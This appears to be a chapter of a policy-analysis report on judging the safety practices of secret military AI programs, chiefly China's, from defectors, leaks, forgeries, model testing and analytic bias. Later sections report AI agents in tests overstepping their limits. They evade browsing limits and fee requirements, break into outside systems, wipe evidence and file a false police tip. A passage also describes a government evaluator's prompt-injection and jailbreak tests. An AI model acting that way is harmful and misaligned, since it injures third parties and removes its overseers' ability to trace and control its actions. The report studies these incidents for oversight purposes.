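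An analyst can also use the 22 practices as a checklist when reading procurement documents. If the PLA begins to ask for independent red teams or explicit error limits for generative AI in its tenders, the ideas have probably spread from the experts to the buyers, though not necessarily because of the dialogue. Analysts should check American procurement requests in the same way.

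## Using defectors, leaks and the movements of researchers

Governments choose which experts they send to a dialogue, but not who defects or leaks files. Insiders who talk without permission may describe a program's daily conduct, which outsiders have few other ways to observe. But they may also lie, exaggerate or repeat rumours, and outsiders can seldom question them.

### Five tests for a human source

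The best-known failure to test a source involved an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of him. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his account at the United Nations the following February. After the invasion, investigators found no such plants. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry published in 2005, has enough detail to show how he would have fared on five basic tests.

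| Test | Question | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Did the source see it or only hear of it? | His office had fired him in 1995, the year in which he said its secret program began |
| Motive | What does the source gain by telling it? | He needed help to settle in Germany, and reported less once he had residency |
| Checkable detail | Could a false detail be exposed? | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he gave for the mobile plants |
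| Independent agreement | Does anyone with separate access confirm it? | Three others gave one report each; one later recanted, and the CIA had already judged another a fabricator |
| Change over time | Does the story grow or shift? | His account "improved" markedly, then dried up |

American analysts learned of Curveball's dismissal only after the war, but they knew about the wall in 2001 and guessed that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. If satellite images contradicted true accounts this badly 5% of the time and false ones 30% of the time (illustrative figures), an analyst who was 80% sure that Curveball's account was true should have dropped to 40%.

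Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre defended him because his reports were detailed, technically sound and partly confirmed. A CIA officer objected that the confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described. She was right, because an engineer who had worked at a site could describe its buildings whether or not anyone made weapons there. The Defense Intelligence Agency also circulated almost 100 reports from him, which made one man's story look like a large body of evidence.

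Few people had tested Curveball in person. Prados (2007) notes in *The Record on Curveball* that only one American met him before the war, and that his statements were translated from English and Arabic into German and then back into English. The CIA did not question him until March 2004. Outsiders who read a newspaper interview with a defector are usually at least as far from the source, and should ask who translated it and what the interviewer left out.

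### How sources drift

A source whose income, residence or reputation depends on new information has a reason to keep supplying it after his knowledge runs out. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article by a former CIA officer, lists loss of access, fear of being dropped and a wish for more money among the reasons sources invent things. Interviewers make this worse when their questions reveal what they hope to hear. Fame has a similar effect, because journalists ask well-known defectors about subjects they know little about. Alibek, for example, knew the organisation he had helped to run, but had only hearsay about the Sverdlovsk accident.

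Analysts can allow for drift in a source's account by dating each statement and giving most weight to what the source said before any reward or publicity. A source may also add details honestly, because interviewers learn to ask better questions. It is more worrying if the source contradicts an earlier firm statement, or adds a detail only after a newspaper has printed it.

Mulligan writes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their AI work, and that some will want to hear that only the United States can ensure careful development. A source who defects because he believes this has a personal stake in thinking that his old program was careless. His account could still be true, but it needs the same checks as a paid source's.

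### Authenticity, selection and sales talk in leaked files

Leaked files can be more candid than defectors' accounts because the people who wrote them seldom expected outsiders to read them. Four recent leaks came from Chinese companies that sell hacking, surveillance or propaganda tools to the state. On 16 February 2024 someone anonymously posted files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor with about 70 employees. In 2025 files became public from GoLaxy, which analyses and tries to shape public opinion; Geedge Networks, which makes censorship and monitoring equipment; and Knownsec, a security company.

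There is good evidence that the i-Soon files are authentic. Two employees confirmed the leak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, provides stronger evidence. Internet addresses in the files matched known attacks, and researchers at other companies told HarfangLab that some matched attacks nobody had made public, which a forger could not have copied. HarfangLab still warns that someone could have removed or altered individual documents without leaving a trace.

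The GoLaxy evidence is more mixed. In The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the company calls the information about it "misinformation", but former US officials confirm its partnerships with Chinese intelligence and security agencies. After the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy removed mentions of its national security work from its website. The deletions suggest that the company was embarrassed by those ties, but they don't confirm the leaked files' description of its technology. The Vanderbilt University researchers who obtained the files have published them in Goldstein's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, so anyone who reads Chinese can check a quotation.

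Selection by leakers is harder to detect. The i-Soon leaker left a note complaining about the company, but NPR (2024) points out that a competitor or an intelligence service could also have leaked the files. An angry employee would probably choose files about pay, and a rival would choose files that drive away customers. Neither would have much reason to include dull test reports, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence that nobody wrote any.

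The Knownsec leak shows how much selection can matter. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* describes more than 12,000 files, but DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) relies mainly on 65 documents that one person re-uploaded after the original post disappeared. If 100 of the 12,000 files concerned testing, a random sample of 65 would include none of them 58% of the time. Someone chose these 65 as an introduction to the leak, so they are not a random sample.

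Contractors' files also contain a lot of sales talk. In one document, GoLaxy claims that its propaganda system can already "perform rapid counterattacks" and has had political effects. Two Vanderbilt researchers took this largely at face value and called such propaganda "operational". In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) compared the files with purchase records and company websites and concluded that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing. Her reading is safer because it doesn't depend on a company's description of its own product.

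Minutes and progress reports deserve more trust than brochures, because engineers who hide a problem from their own team make it harder to solve. Benson and Goldstein (2026) report in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that Geedge researchers discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that train AI, and then switched to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein use this finding to argue for stricter American export controls, so readers should also consider what they may have left out from the same minutes.

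### What the contractor leaks show about care

Published analyses of the four leaks contain no account of how anyone tested an AI system for harm. The closest evidence is indirect.

| Company | Closest evidence of care | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Software that logs what operators do, and authorises and records each tool they download | Seems designed to supervise staff and score their work |
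| GoLaxy | Human operators still run most systems of this kind | The technology may not yet work without them |
| Geedge | Engineers recorded limits and changed the design | The limits concerned computing power, not mistakes about people |
| Knownsec | A testing group in Beijing checks products before delivery | It checks stability and readiness for use |

The clearest gap is in the evidence on Geedge, whose researchers explored using language models to profile people the authorities considered "harmful" and predict what they would do. A careful team would measure how often such a system flags harmless people. Benson and Goldstein report no such figure and say the system's real accuracy is unclear.

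The i-Soon chats are better evidence about the state itself. Employees discussed exaggerating their abilities to officials who lacked the technical knowledge to notice, according to Mind Matters (2024), which summarises an Associated Press report. HarfangLab found that i-Soon's tool for steering opinion on Twitter could do little of what its name implied, and suspected that the company had added the feature to satisfy a client or match a tender. If so, at least some police bureaus accepted software without testing it properly, and a supplier may meet a strict tender requirement only on paper. However, i-Soon's known customers were mostly police bodies, and a missile unit may check its purchases more carefully.

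### Insiders who have described safety practice

The clearest public accounts by insiders of safety practice in state AI programs come from Israel and the United States rather than China. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army checked several hundred of the software's choices by hand, found about 90% correct, and then approved it for wide use. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

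The officers said they had used the system themselves, and six accounts are harder to dismiss than one. But outsiders can't question them, and all six chose to speak to a magazine critical of the war. If they are right, the army did test the system. A random sample of 400 would measure a 10% error rate to within about three points, which is reasonably precise. On their account, the army failed to limit the system's use and keep adequate human control, because it knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and still let officers approve targets in seconds.

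CNN's four sources on the Chinese ship similarly described one failure and the check that caught it. Neither case involved a defector. The four Chinese leaks contain nothing comparable about a military command, which is unsurprising because they came from suppliers.

### What staff movements can show

Analysts can also learn from where people work, even if none of them talk. Medvedev found the Urals contamination partly because he knew which colleagues had gone to the secret stations. Analysts of AI programs could similarly track when testers and safety specialists join or leave defence institutes.

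In a job advertisement, as in a purchase notice, the employer describes what it thinks it needs. An advertisement for someone to test target recognition under jamming is good evidence that the institute does such work, but it does not show whether the post is new or a replacement. Job titles can mislead. A "test engineer" may only check that software runs, and *anquan gongchengshi* (安全工程师), "safety engineer", is a common Chinese title for people who prevent workplace accidents. The analyst should read the listed duties and save a copy, since advertisements soon disappear.

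Shared appointments show that knowledge could pass between two organizations. Ohlberg reports that Eefung, a company that monitors public opinion, runs a joint data-processing centre with the computer science school of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. A safety specialist with posts at a university and a weapons institute could bring good test methods to the institute, but may equally be there to improve its models or only to lend it prestige.

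Cuts to a testing office are easier to interpret than one person's move. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. This is strong evidence that the Pentagon reduced its capacity for independent checks, though the armed services also run their own tests. China's PLA does not publish comparable staff numbers, so a similar cut there could go unnoticed.

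Travel limits are better evidence of secrecy than of safety practice. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A program would want to prevent that whether or not it was careful about safety. The limits also reduce what foreigners can learn, since fewer Chinese researchers will talk to them at conferences. A researcher who stays away may instead lack a visa or the money for a ticket.

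China's 2025 rules on military information online make this work even harder. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, expect the rules to curb what internet users and military bloggers share, and engineers may also remove military work from their online profiles.

### Errors in matching names

An analyst following a researcher's career has to decide whether two records concern the same person. This is difficult with Chinese names in Latin letters, because many different names are spelled alike. One of the leaked Knownsec staff email addresses is a surname, an initial and the number 13, which suggests that about a dozen colleagues at that company already had the same surname and initial.

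Even a small error rate in matching names can create most of the apparent moves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 2,000 safety researchers join defence institutes in a year, and that software wrongly links 3% of the others to a namesake at such an institute. The software will report about 79 moves, of which 59 are false. It also makes the opposite error when a researcher changes the spelling of their name and seems to vanish.

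Analysts should match researchers' names by their Chinese characters rather than the Latin spelling, and accept that someone has moved only when other evidence supports it, such as co-authors, research topic or a dated staff page. They should publish counts by role instead of names, because a wrong match could expose an innocent person to sanctions or to suspicion at home.

### Forged documents and invented sources

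Before generative AI, forgers often made careless mistakes that exposed them. In October 2002, American agencies received documents that appeared to record a uranium deal between Niger and Iraq, but the CIA took months to examine them. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found misspelled words, wrong official titles, an outdated law, and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

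A language model could have corrected most of those mistakes in minutes, so their absence is now much weaker evidence that a document is genuine. Suppose that 95% of genuine documents pass a check of spelling, dates and titles, and that 10% of forgeries used to pass. An analyst who initially thought a document equally likely to be genuine or forged would have been 90% sure it was genuine once it passed. If 80% of forgeries now pass, the analyst would be only 54% sure.

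Fake sources have also become easier to create. Mulligan writes that someone with a plausible job title can give an AI model his colleagues' names, his organisation's structure and his own earlier reports, and get a steady supply of believable secrets. He can also produce supporting photographs and documents that once required the help of an intelligence service. An anonymous post by a "former PLA test engineer" should therefore count for almost nothing by itself, even if its jargon is correct.

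A leaked document is still hard to forge if it contains facts that were secret when it appeared and that someone else can confirm. The best example is the i-Soon files, which matched unpublished attacks. Large leaks are also harder to forge, because thousands of chat messages have to agree with one another and with outside events, though AI will make that easier to fake. Digital signatures, which many mail servers attach to messages, can confirm that an email came from a given organisation and that nobody has changed it.

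Because AI can fabricate leaks, an organisation can also dismiss a genuine leak as an AI fake, and such a denial deserves no more weight than any other.

AI also helps people read leaks. HarfangLab used public language models to translate and summarise the i-Soon conversations. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein describes pasting parts of the Chinese files into a model overnight to find out what they were. He then asked Benson, who speaks Mandarin and was sceptical at first, to study them. Review by someone who knows the language is essential, because a model can produce a fluent but wrong translation whether the document is genuine or forged.

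## Testing released models and looking for traces of accidents

Anyone can run a released AI model and see how it behaves, whereas outsiders can trust a leaked file only if they can show that it is genuine. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the PLA builds on some of them. Outsiders can also examine weapons that crash and accidents that affect people outside the program.

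### What tests of Chinese models found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs some of the most detailed public tests of Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

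The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. To check their setup, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then tested the model's safeguards, sometimes with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Hid hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents the model was working on, using 31 public attacks | No public attack worked. Attacks tailored to the model needed more attempts than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones |
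| Malicious hacking requests | Made 30 requests with a plainly hostile purpose, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Writing attack code | Set 10 long tasks without an openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked a private set of questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to how a request is worded than to the work it involves. The result on attack code comes from only ten tasks, so the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%.

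Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI scored it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have used for training. Z.ai published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The model's resistance to hijacking may mean that the company did safety work it never described, or it may be a by-product of greater general ability, which Ren and colleagues found raises many safety scores.

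Results for one Chinese model don't reliably predict results for the next. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines* that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from a 2025 CAISI evaluation. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did much better. The ratio also doesn't show how often the agents follow such instructions, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% are both twelvefold differences.

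CAISI may have a motive to make Chinese models look bad. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, which announced the 2025 results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results, which a biased tester might have played down. Anyone can repeat the public tests on the same weights, though not the private ones on biology and hacking.

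Chinese developers have made stronger claims than CAISI's results support. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek's own technical report was more favourable. CAISI did not test DeepSeek's online service, which may have extra filters, and concedes that results there might differ. The best check would be for CAISI and Concordia AI, which assessed a later version of V4 Pro, to test the same version and compare results.

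### From a company's product to a military system

A PLA unit that downloads GLM-5.2 avoids any filters that Z.ai runs on its own service, and it can remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Party, though he accepts that practical friction slows the military's use of commercial AI. The PLA doesn't need to make such a request when a model's weights are open, so his argument matters more for closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen-3.7, where the company would have to supply a version without safeguards.

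American companies also supply their government with models whose outer filters are switched off. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 this way to measure what the strongest American models could do. The filters were off because the testing required it, so this is not evidence of what the Pentagon receives for daily use.

A military can have good reason to remove a model's refusals, since a unit that defends networks needs a model that will discuss attack code. A model's resistance to hijacking matters more, because an enemy could plant instructions in a document that it expects the PLA to capture and feed to an AI system. Retraining on military data could weaken that resistance.

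Tests of GLM-5.2 are therefore good evidence of Z.ai's practice but almost no evidence of the unit's, because careful and careless units could both start from the same download. An analyst would learn more about the unit from a paper that reports hijacking tests before and after retraining, or from a tender for software that screens what the model reads. Outsiders know a good deal about which models the PLA builds on but hardly anything about who checks them afterwards.

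### What recovered weapons show

Armies can't easily keep a weapon secret once it has crashed on enemy territory. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and said it could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small processor that companies sell for robots and cameras. It navigated largely by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, and it had a modem for mobile phone networks.

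The processor is strong evidence that the drone could recognise objects without outside help, because a drone that a pilot steers throughout would hardly need such a processor. It does not show whether the drone could attack without a person's approval. The modem could have let an operator watch and intervene, at least where there was phone coverage.

The drone's software would be much better evidence. It might contain a list of target types, a minimum confidence for attacking, or a command to abort. It could also show whether the V2U has the limits on targets, area and duration that Russia described to the United Nations. But the memory may be destroyed or encrypted, and finding a limit in the code would not show that operators had switched it on.

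Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, and it publicizes their foreign parts partly to win tighter sanctions. Anyone with access to the wreckage can check which processor it contains, but the claim about target selection is harder to verify. Recovered drones are also an unusual sample, since many malfunctioned or lost their signal.

This method is of little use for China, which has not fought a major war in decades. Chinese drones have crashed in other countries' wars, but these were export models, mostly flown by remote control, so they are poor evidence of the systems the PLA keeps for itself.

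### How long known AI accidents stayed hidden

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

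Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions banned logging in and entering personal data but did not mention forms. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

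Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's own report says it told them on 8 October. The police had the tip all along but had treated it as spam. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the public would almost certainly never have heard of it.

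Three other cases from 2026 took even longer to come out.

| What happened | Date | Made public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | 18 June | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
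| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |

The January case shows how hard detection can be even for a company that keeps logs and wants to look. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review in July only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the search left out some runs with internet access, and found it in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

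Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the real internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package. When researchers replayed that case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

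Google's first account of the Gemini case may be right, but it may need similar caution because Anthropic's first explanation was similar. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the testing company Irregular blamed human error, saying that the name of a fictional target matched a real web domain and that some tests had internet access by mistake. Google said it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's conduct and its developers' intentions.

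At least one government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, has reported accidents in its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), agents it was testing created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. The institute exists to test models and inform the public about their risks, so its openness is a poor guide to how an intelligence service would behave.

### What a silent program would leave behind

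Outsiders can find some accidents without the developer's help. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a web security service that AI agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. It identifies about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. It links some of the activity to OpenAI, partly because other investigators had already attributed similar groups of agents to the company.

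A second team, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), spent 48 hours investigating the same events using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, they found that agents had entered some staging environments, the copies of websites that developers use for testing. But some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

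Outsiders could identify an accident in a secret program only if a trace survived, someone recognised it as the work of an AI, and someone connected it to the program. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 20% and 30% (invented figures), outsiders would identify 3% of such accidents. An intelligence service's accidents would be especially hard to attribute, because the service already disguises its traffic. A victim who noticed a runaway hacking agent would probably take it for ordinary espionage.

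Digital traces are much easier to erase than radioactive fallout, which the Soviet government could not take back after Kyshtym. A website owner can delete a log in seconds, and many systems delete logs automatically after a few weeks. A log entry may also show only that some program requested a page, without anything like an isotope ratio to indicate the cause. But anyone can copy a log perfectly. Cable and colleagues collected their data in time and published it for download, so the traces they found will outlast the original records.

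Sudden rule changes may also be traces of an accident. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its discoveries. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. If a PLA command abruptly banned agents from connected networks or ordered isolated test computers, an analyst could reasonably suspect an accident.

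But organisations also change their rules after other people's accidents, as Anthropic did when it began its review after OpenAI's disclosure. A Chinese ban in October 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of a Chinese accident. A ban on one named system at one command, in a month with no publicised accidents elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. Xi's purges have removed so many officers that the dismissal of a general who oversaw AI is weak evidence of an accident. The evidence would be stronger if a software institute lost its director and its chief tester in the same month and the PLA then stopped buying the system they had worked on. Even then, corruption in the purchase could explain all three events.

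The next table gives rough guesses, based on these cases, for a program in a country where insiders seldom talk to reporters. The percentages are the chances within a year.

| Kind of accident | Who outside could notice | Public hears of the event | Public learns that AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer inside a closed network | Almost nobody | 2% | 2% |
| An agent strays onto the open internet | Website owners, services that keep logs | 20% | 5% |
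| A weapon hits the wrong target abroad | Victims, journalists, satellite operators | 90% | 15% |

The first row should be higher for an American program, since four people told CNN about the false report on the Chinese ship. The last row also applies to the United States, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. An analyst who treats years without a reported AI accident as evidence of care should use the last column, because an accident can become public without anyone outside the program learning that AI contributed.

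## Checking for mirror-imaging and other analytic bias

People who guess at the habits of a secret foreign program usually start from the programs they know at home. Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. In 1977 American intelligence agencies had evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it on the grounds that South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use the bomb. In 1998 India's nuclear tests surprised experts who had assumed its new government would be too afraid of American sanctions to test. Heuer accepts that analysts with no insight into the other side's thinking may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but he warns them to put little confidence in the result.

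### Two forms of the error in debates about AI

One form of mirror-imaging is to assume that another army tests its AI as we do because it fears the same failures. The fears are often similar. Bresnick notes that Chinese specialists describe several obstacles that the US military also seems to face, such as insecure networks and AI that soldiers can't trust. Jamming and fog also affect a target detector in much the same way in any army. But the step from similar worries to similar testing, where the Hanford analogy failed, holds only if both armies have the money, the inspectors, and officers who dare to report a failure.

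The other form of mirror-imaging is to assume that the rival is our opposite and must therefore be careless. The analyst still reasons from their own country, taking a list of American safeguards and assuming that the rival lacks each one. This form is harder to notice because it seems to correct the first.

An analyst can quickly check for both by swapping the names. If the analyst would want more evidence before accepting "the US Army has published no accident reports on this system, so it must be hiding accidents", the same claim about the PLA needs more evidence too.

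### Soviet missiles and Team B

American analysts of Soviet strategy made both errors in turn. In the mid-1960s the intelligence agencies assumed that Moscow wanted only enough long-range missiles to deter an attack, which led them to forecast too few. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former intelligence officer Raymond Garthoff, reports that the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1970, and the 1965 estimate 500 to 800. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then.

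Mirror-imaging could also make a threat look bigger. The Soviet SA-5 air defence missile reached altitudes that made little sense against the tactics of American bombers. Some US estimators wrongly concluded that it must be able to shoot down ballistic missiles, forgetting that the Soviet Union also had to defend itself against other air forces.

In 1976, in reaction to the low forecasts, the CIA's director let a panel of outside experts review the same intelligence, at the urging of a board of presidential advisers. In its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel, known as Team B, named mirror-imaging as perhaps the gravest cause of error in the official estimates, and the missile forecasts support that charge. But the organisers had deliberately picked members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and gave them at most twelve weeks.

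The clearest example of the opposite error concerns submarines. The official estimate gave the Soviet navy little chance of learning to find and track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on detection methods that did not rely on sound. It found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" given this spending, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

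This reasoning is backwards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have such a system, and a 30% chance of missing it if they do (both figures are invented). Finding nothing should lower the estimate to 7%. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the estimate would stay at 20%. Finding nothing could never raise it, because the analyst would also find nothing if the system didn't exist. The spending is a good reason to start with a higher estimate, but the failure to find a system adds no further support.

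Silence about accidents can raise suspicion if careful programs disclose more than careless ones. But an analyst has to give a reason for believing that the particular program would disclose more if it were careful, and its secrecy alone is not enough.

Team B's objection that the chance of a Soviet breakthrough was not zero was a fair criticism of a very firm ten-year forecast. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found some of the panel's technical criticisms valid, but complained that it represented only one segment of opinion. Garthoff was harsher, concluding that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, doubts that the first-strike capability Team B's supporters feared would have brought Moscow any tangible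 political gain.

The episode suggests that a second team reviewing a judgement about the PLA will probably reach a more alarming answer if its members were chosen because they expected one. The team's agreement with the organisers would then be very weak evidence. A fairer design would add a third team that expects a less alarming answer, or choose reviewers with no known view. Heuer describes a CIA office that gave each draft to three accomplished analysts who worked on other countries, because they did not share the authors' assumptions.

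### Forcing Chinese terms into American categories

Team B also criticised American analysts for sorting Soviet ideas into pairs of opposites, such as war and peace or offence and defence, that Soviet thinkers treated as complementary. Analysts of Chinese AI can make a similar mistake with "safety" and "effectiveness" by deciding that Chinese testing does not count as safety work because it aims to make weapons that soldiers will use. That rule would also exclude a good deal of American safety work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy so that the armed forces will adopt them faster.

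Analysts can also misread individual terms. Chinese policy documents often call for technology that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", which usually means that foreign suppliers can't cut it off. An analyst who reads the phrase as a reference to human control would mistake a supply-chain goal for a PLA safeguard.

English has the same problem. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes his memorandum's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here may mean that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended, or only that the offices involved agree with one another. The first reading is far more alarming. A Chinese translator has to choose one, and readers of the translation may never learn that the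 English was ambiguous.

### Uneven comparisons

Comparisons between countries often go wrong because the analyst uses a different kind of evidence for each country. The table puts similar kinds of evidence side by side.

| Kind of evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words | Hegseth's order to put speed first | Xi's call to keep AI "always" under human control |
| Military rules | Published manual on testing AI, and a directive on autonomous weapons | Trial guidelines on joint operations, not released in full |
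| Purchasing | New commercial models in use within 30 days of release | Many systems due within three to six months |
| Audits of conduct | Several, by GAO | None published |

Comparisons within a row are reasonably fair, although the purchasing row compares finished commercial models with systems that a contractor still has to build. Comparisons across rows are not fair. Setting Xi's words against American audits makes China look careful and the United States careless, while setting the Pentagon's manual against the PLA's short deadlines does the reverse. Both comparisons are common in public debate, and people tend to make the one that flatters their own side, often without noticing, because they know their own side's rules and the other side's scandals.

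A simple count of known failures would also be misleading in the last row, making the PLA look flawless because Chinese auditors have published no shortcomings while American auditors have documented dozens.

### Who gains from the answer

Team B accused the drafters of the official estimates of playing down the Soviet buildup because of its implications for arms talks. Garthoff thought the military services' own estimates were more susceptible to institutional interests than the CIA's, though the CIA published his history. Analysts of AI have similar interests. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon and officials who want larger budgets gain if Americans believe China is racing ahead carelessly. Diplomats who want talks with Beijing and companies with customers in China gain from a reassuring answer.

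A source's motive affects how strongly its findings count as evidence, even though it does not make them false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disinterested institute would publish an alarming report about 90% of careless programs and 15% of careful ones. Its report should raise an analyst's belief that a program is careless from 50% to 86%. If an institute that benefits from alarm would publish such a report about 90% of careless programs and 60% of careful ones, the same report should raise that belief only to 60%.

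Analysts should therefore ask whether a report's author would have published the opposite result. An institute's past reports can help answer this. If none of them has found a rival less dangerous than expected, or the institute's own government less careful than expected, analysts should give its next report less weight. They should also ask this about their own work, preferably before they begin, by writing down which conclusion would please its funder.

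### The United States as a control case

Collecting more Chinese documents will not cure these biases. Heuer reports that once experienced analysts have the minimum information they need, additional information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate. A better remedy is a control case, a program whose real practice the analyst can find out. For military AI, the best available control case is the United States, because its auditors publish their findings.

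The analyst first sets aside any evidence about the American program that has no Chinese counterpart, such as audits, letters from Congress and staffing orders, leaving only the kind of evidence that outsiders have about the PLA. The analyst scores the program on that evidence alone, then checks the score against the audits.

On a first pass, the Pentagon's record looks good. It has published ethical principles for AI, a detailed guidebook on testing, and a manual that requires test data independent of the contractor's training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a permanent council has coordinated Responsible AI since May 2021, and a 2023 memo authorised ten specialist posts. The defence act for 2026 requires a security policy for AI and a team to set standards for testing models. An outsider who found equivalent Chinese documents would probably call the PLA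 careful.

The audits are less favorable. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs.

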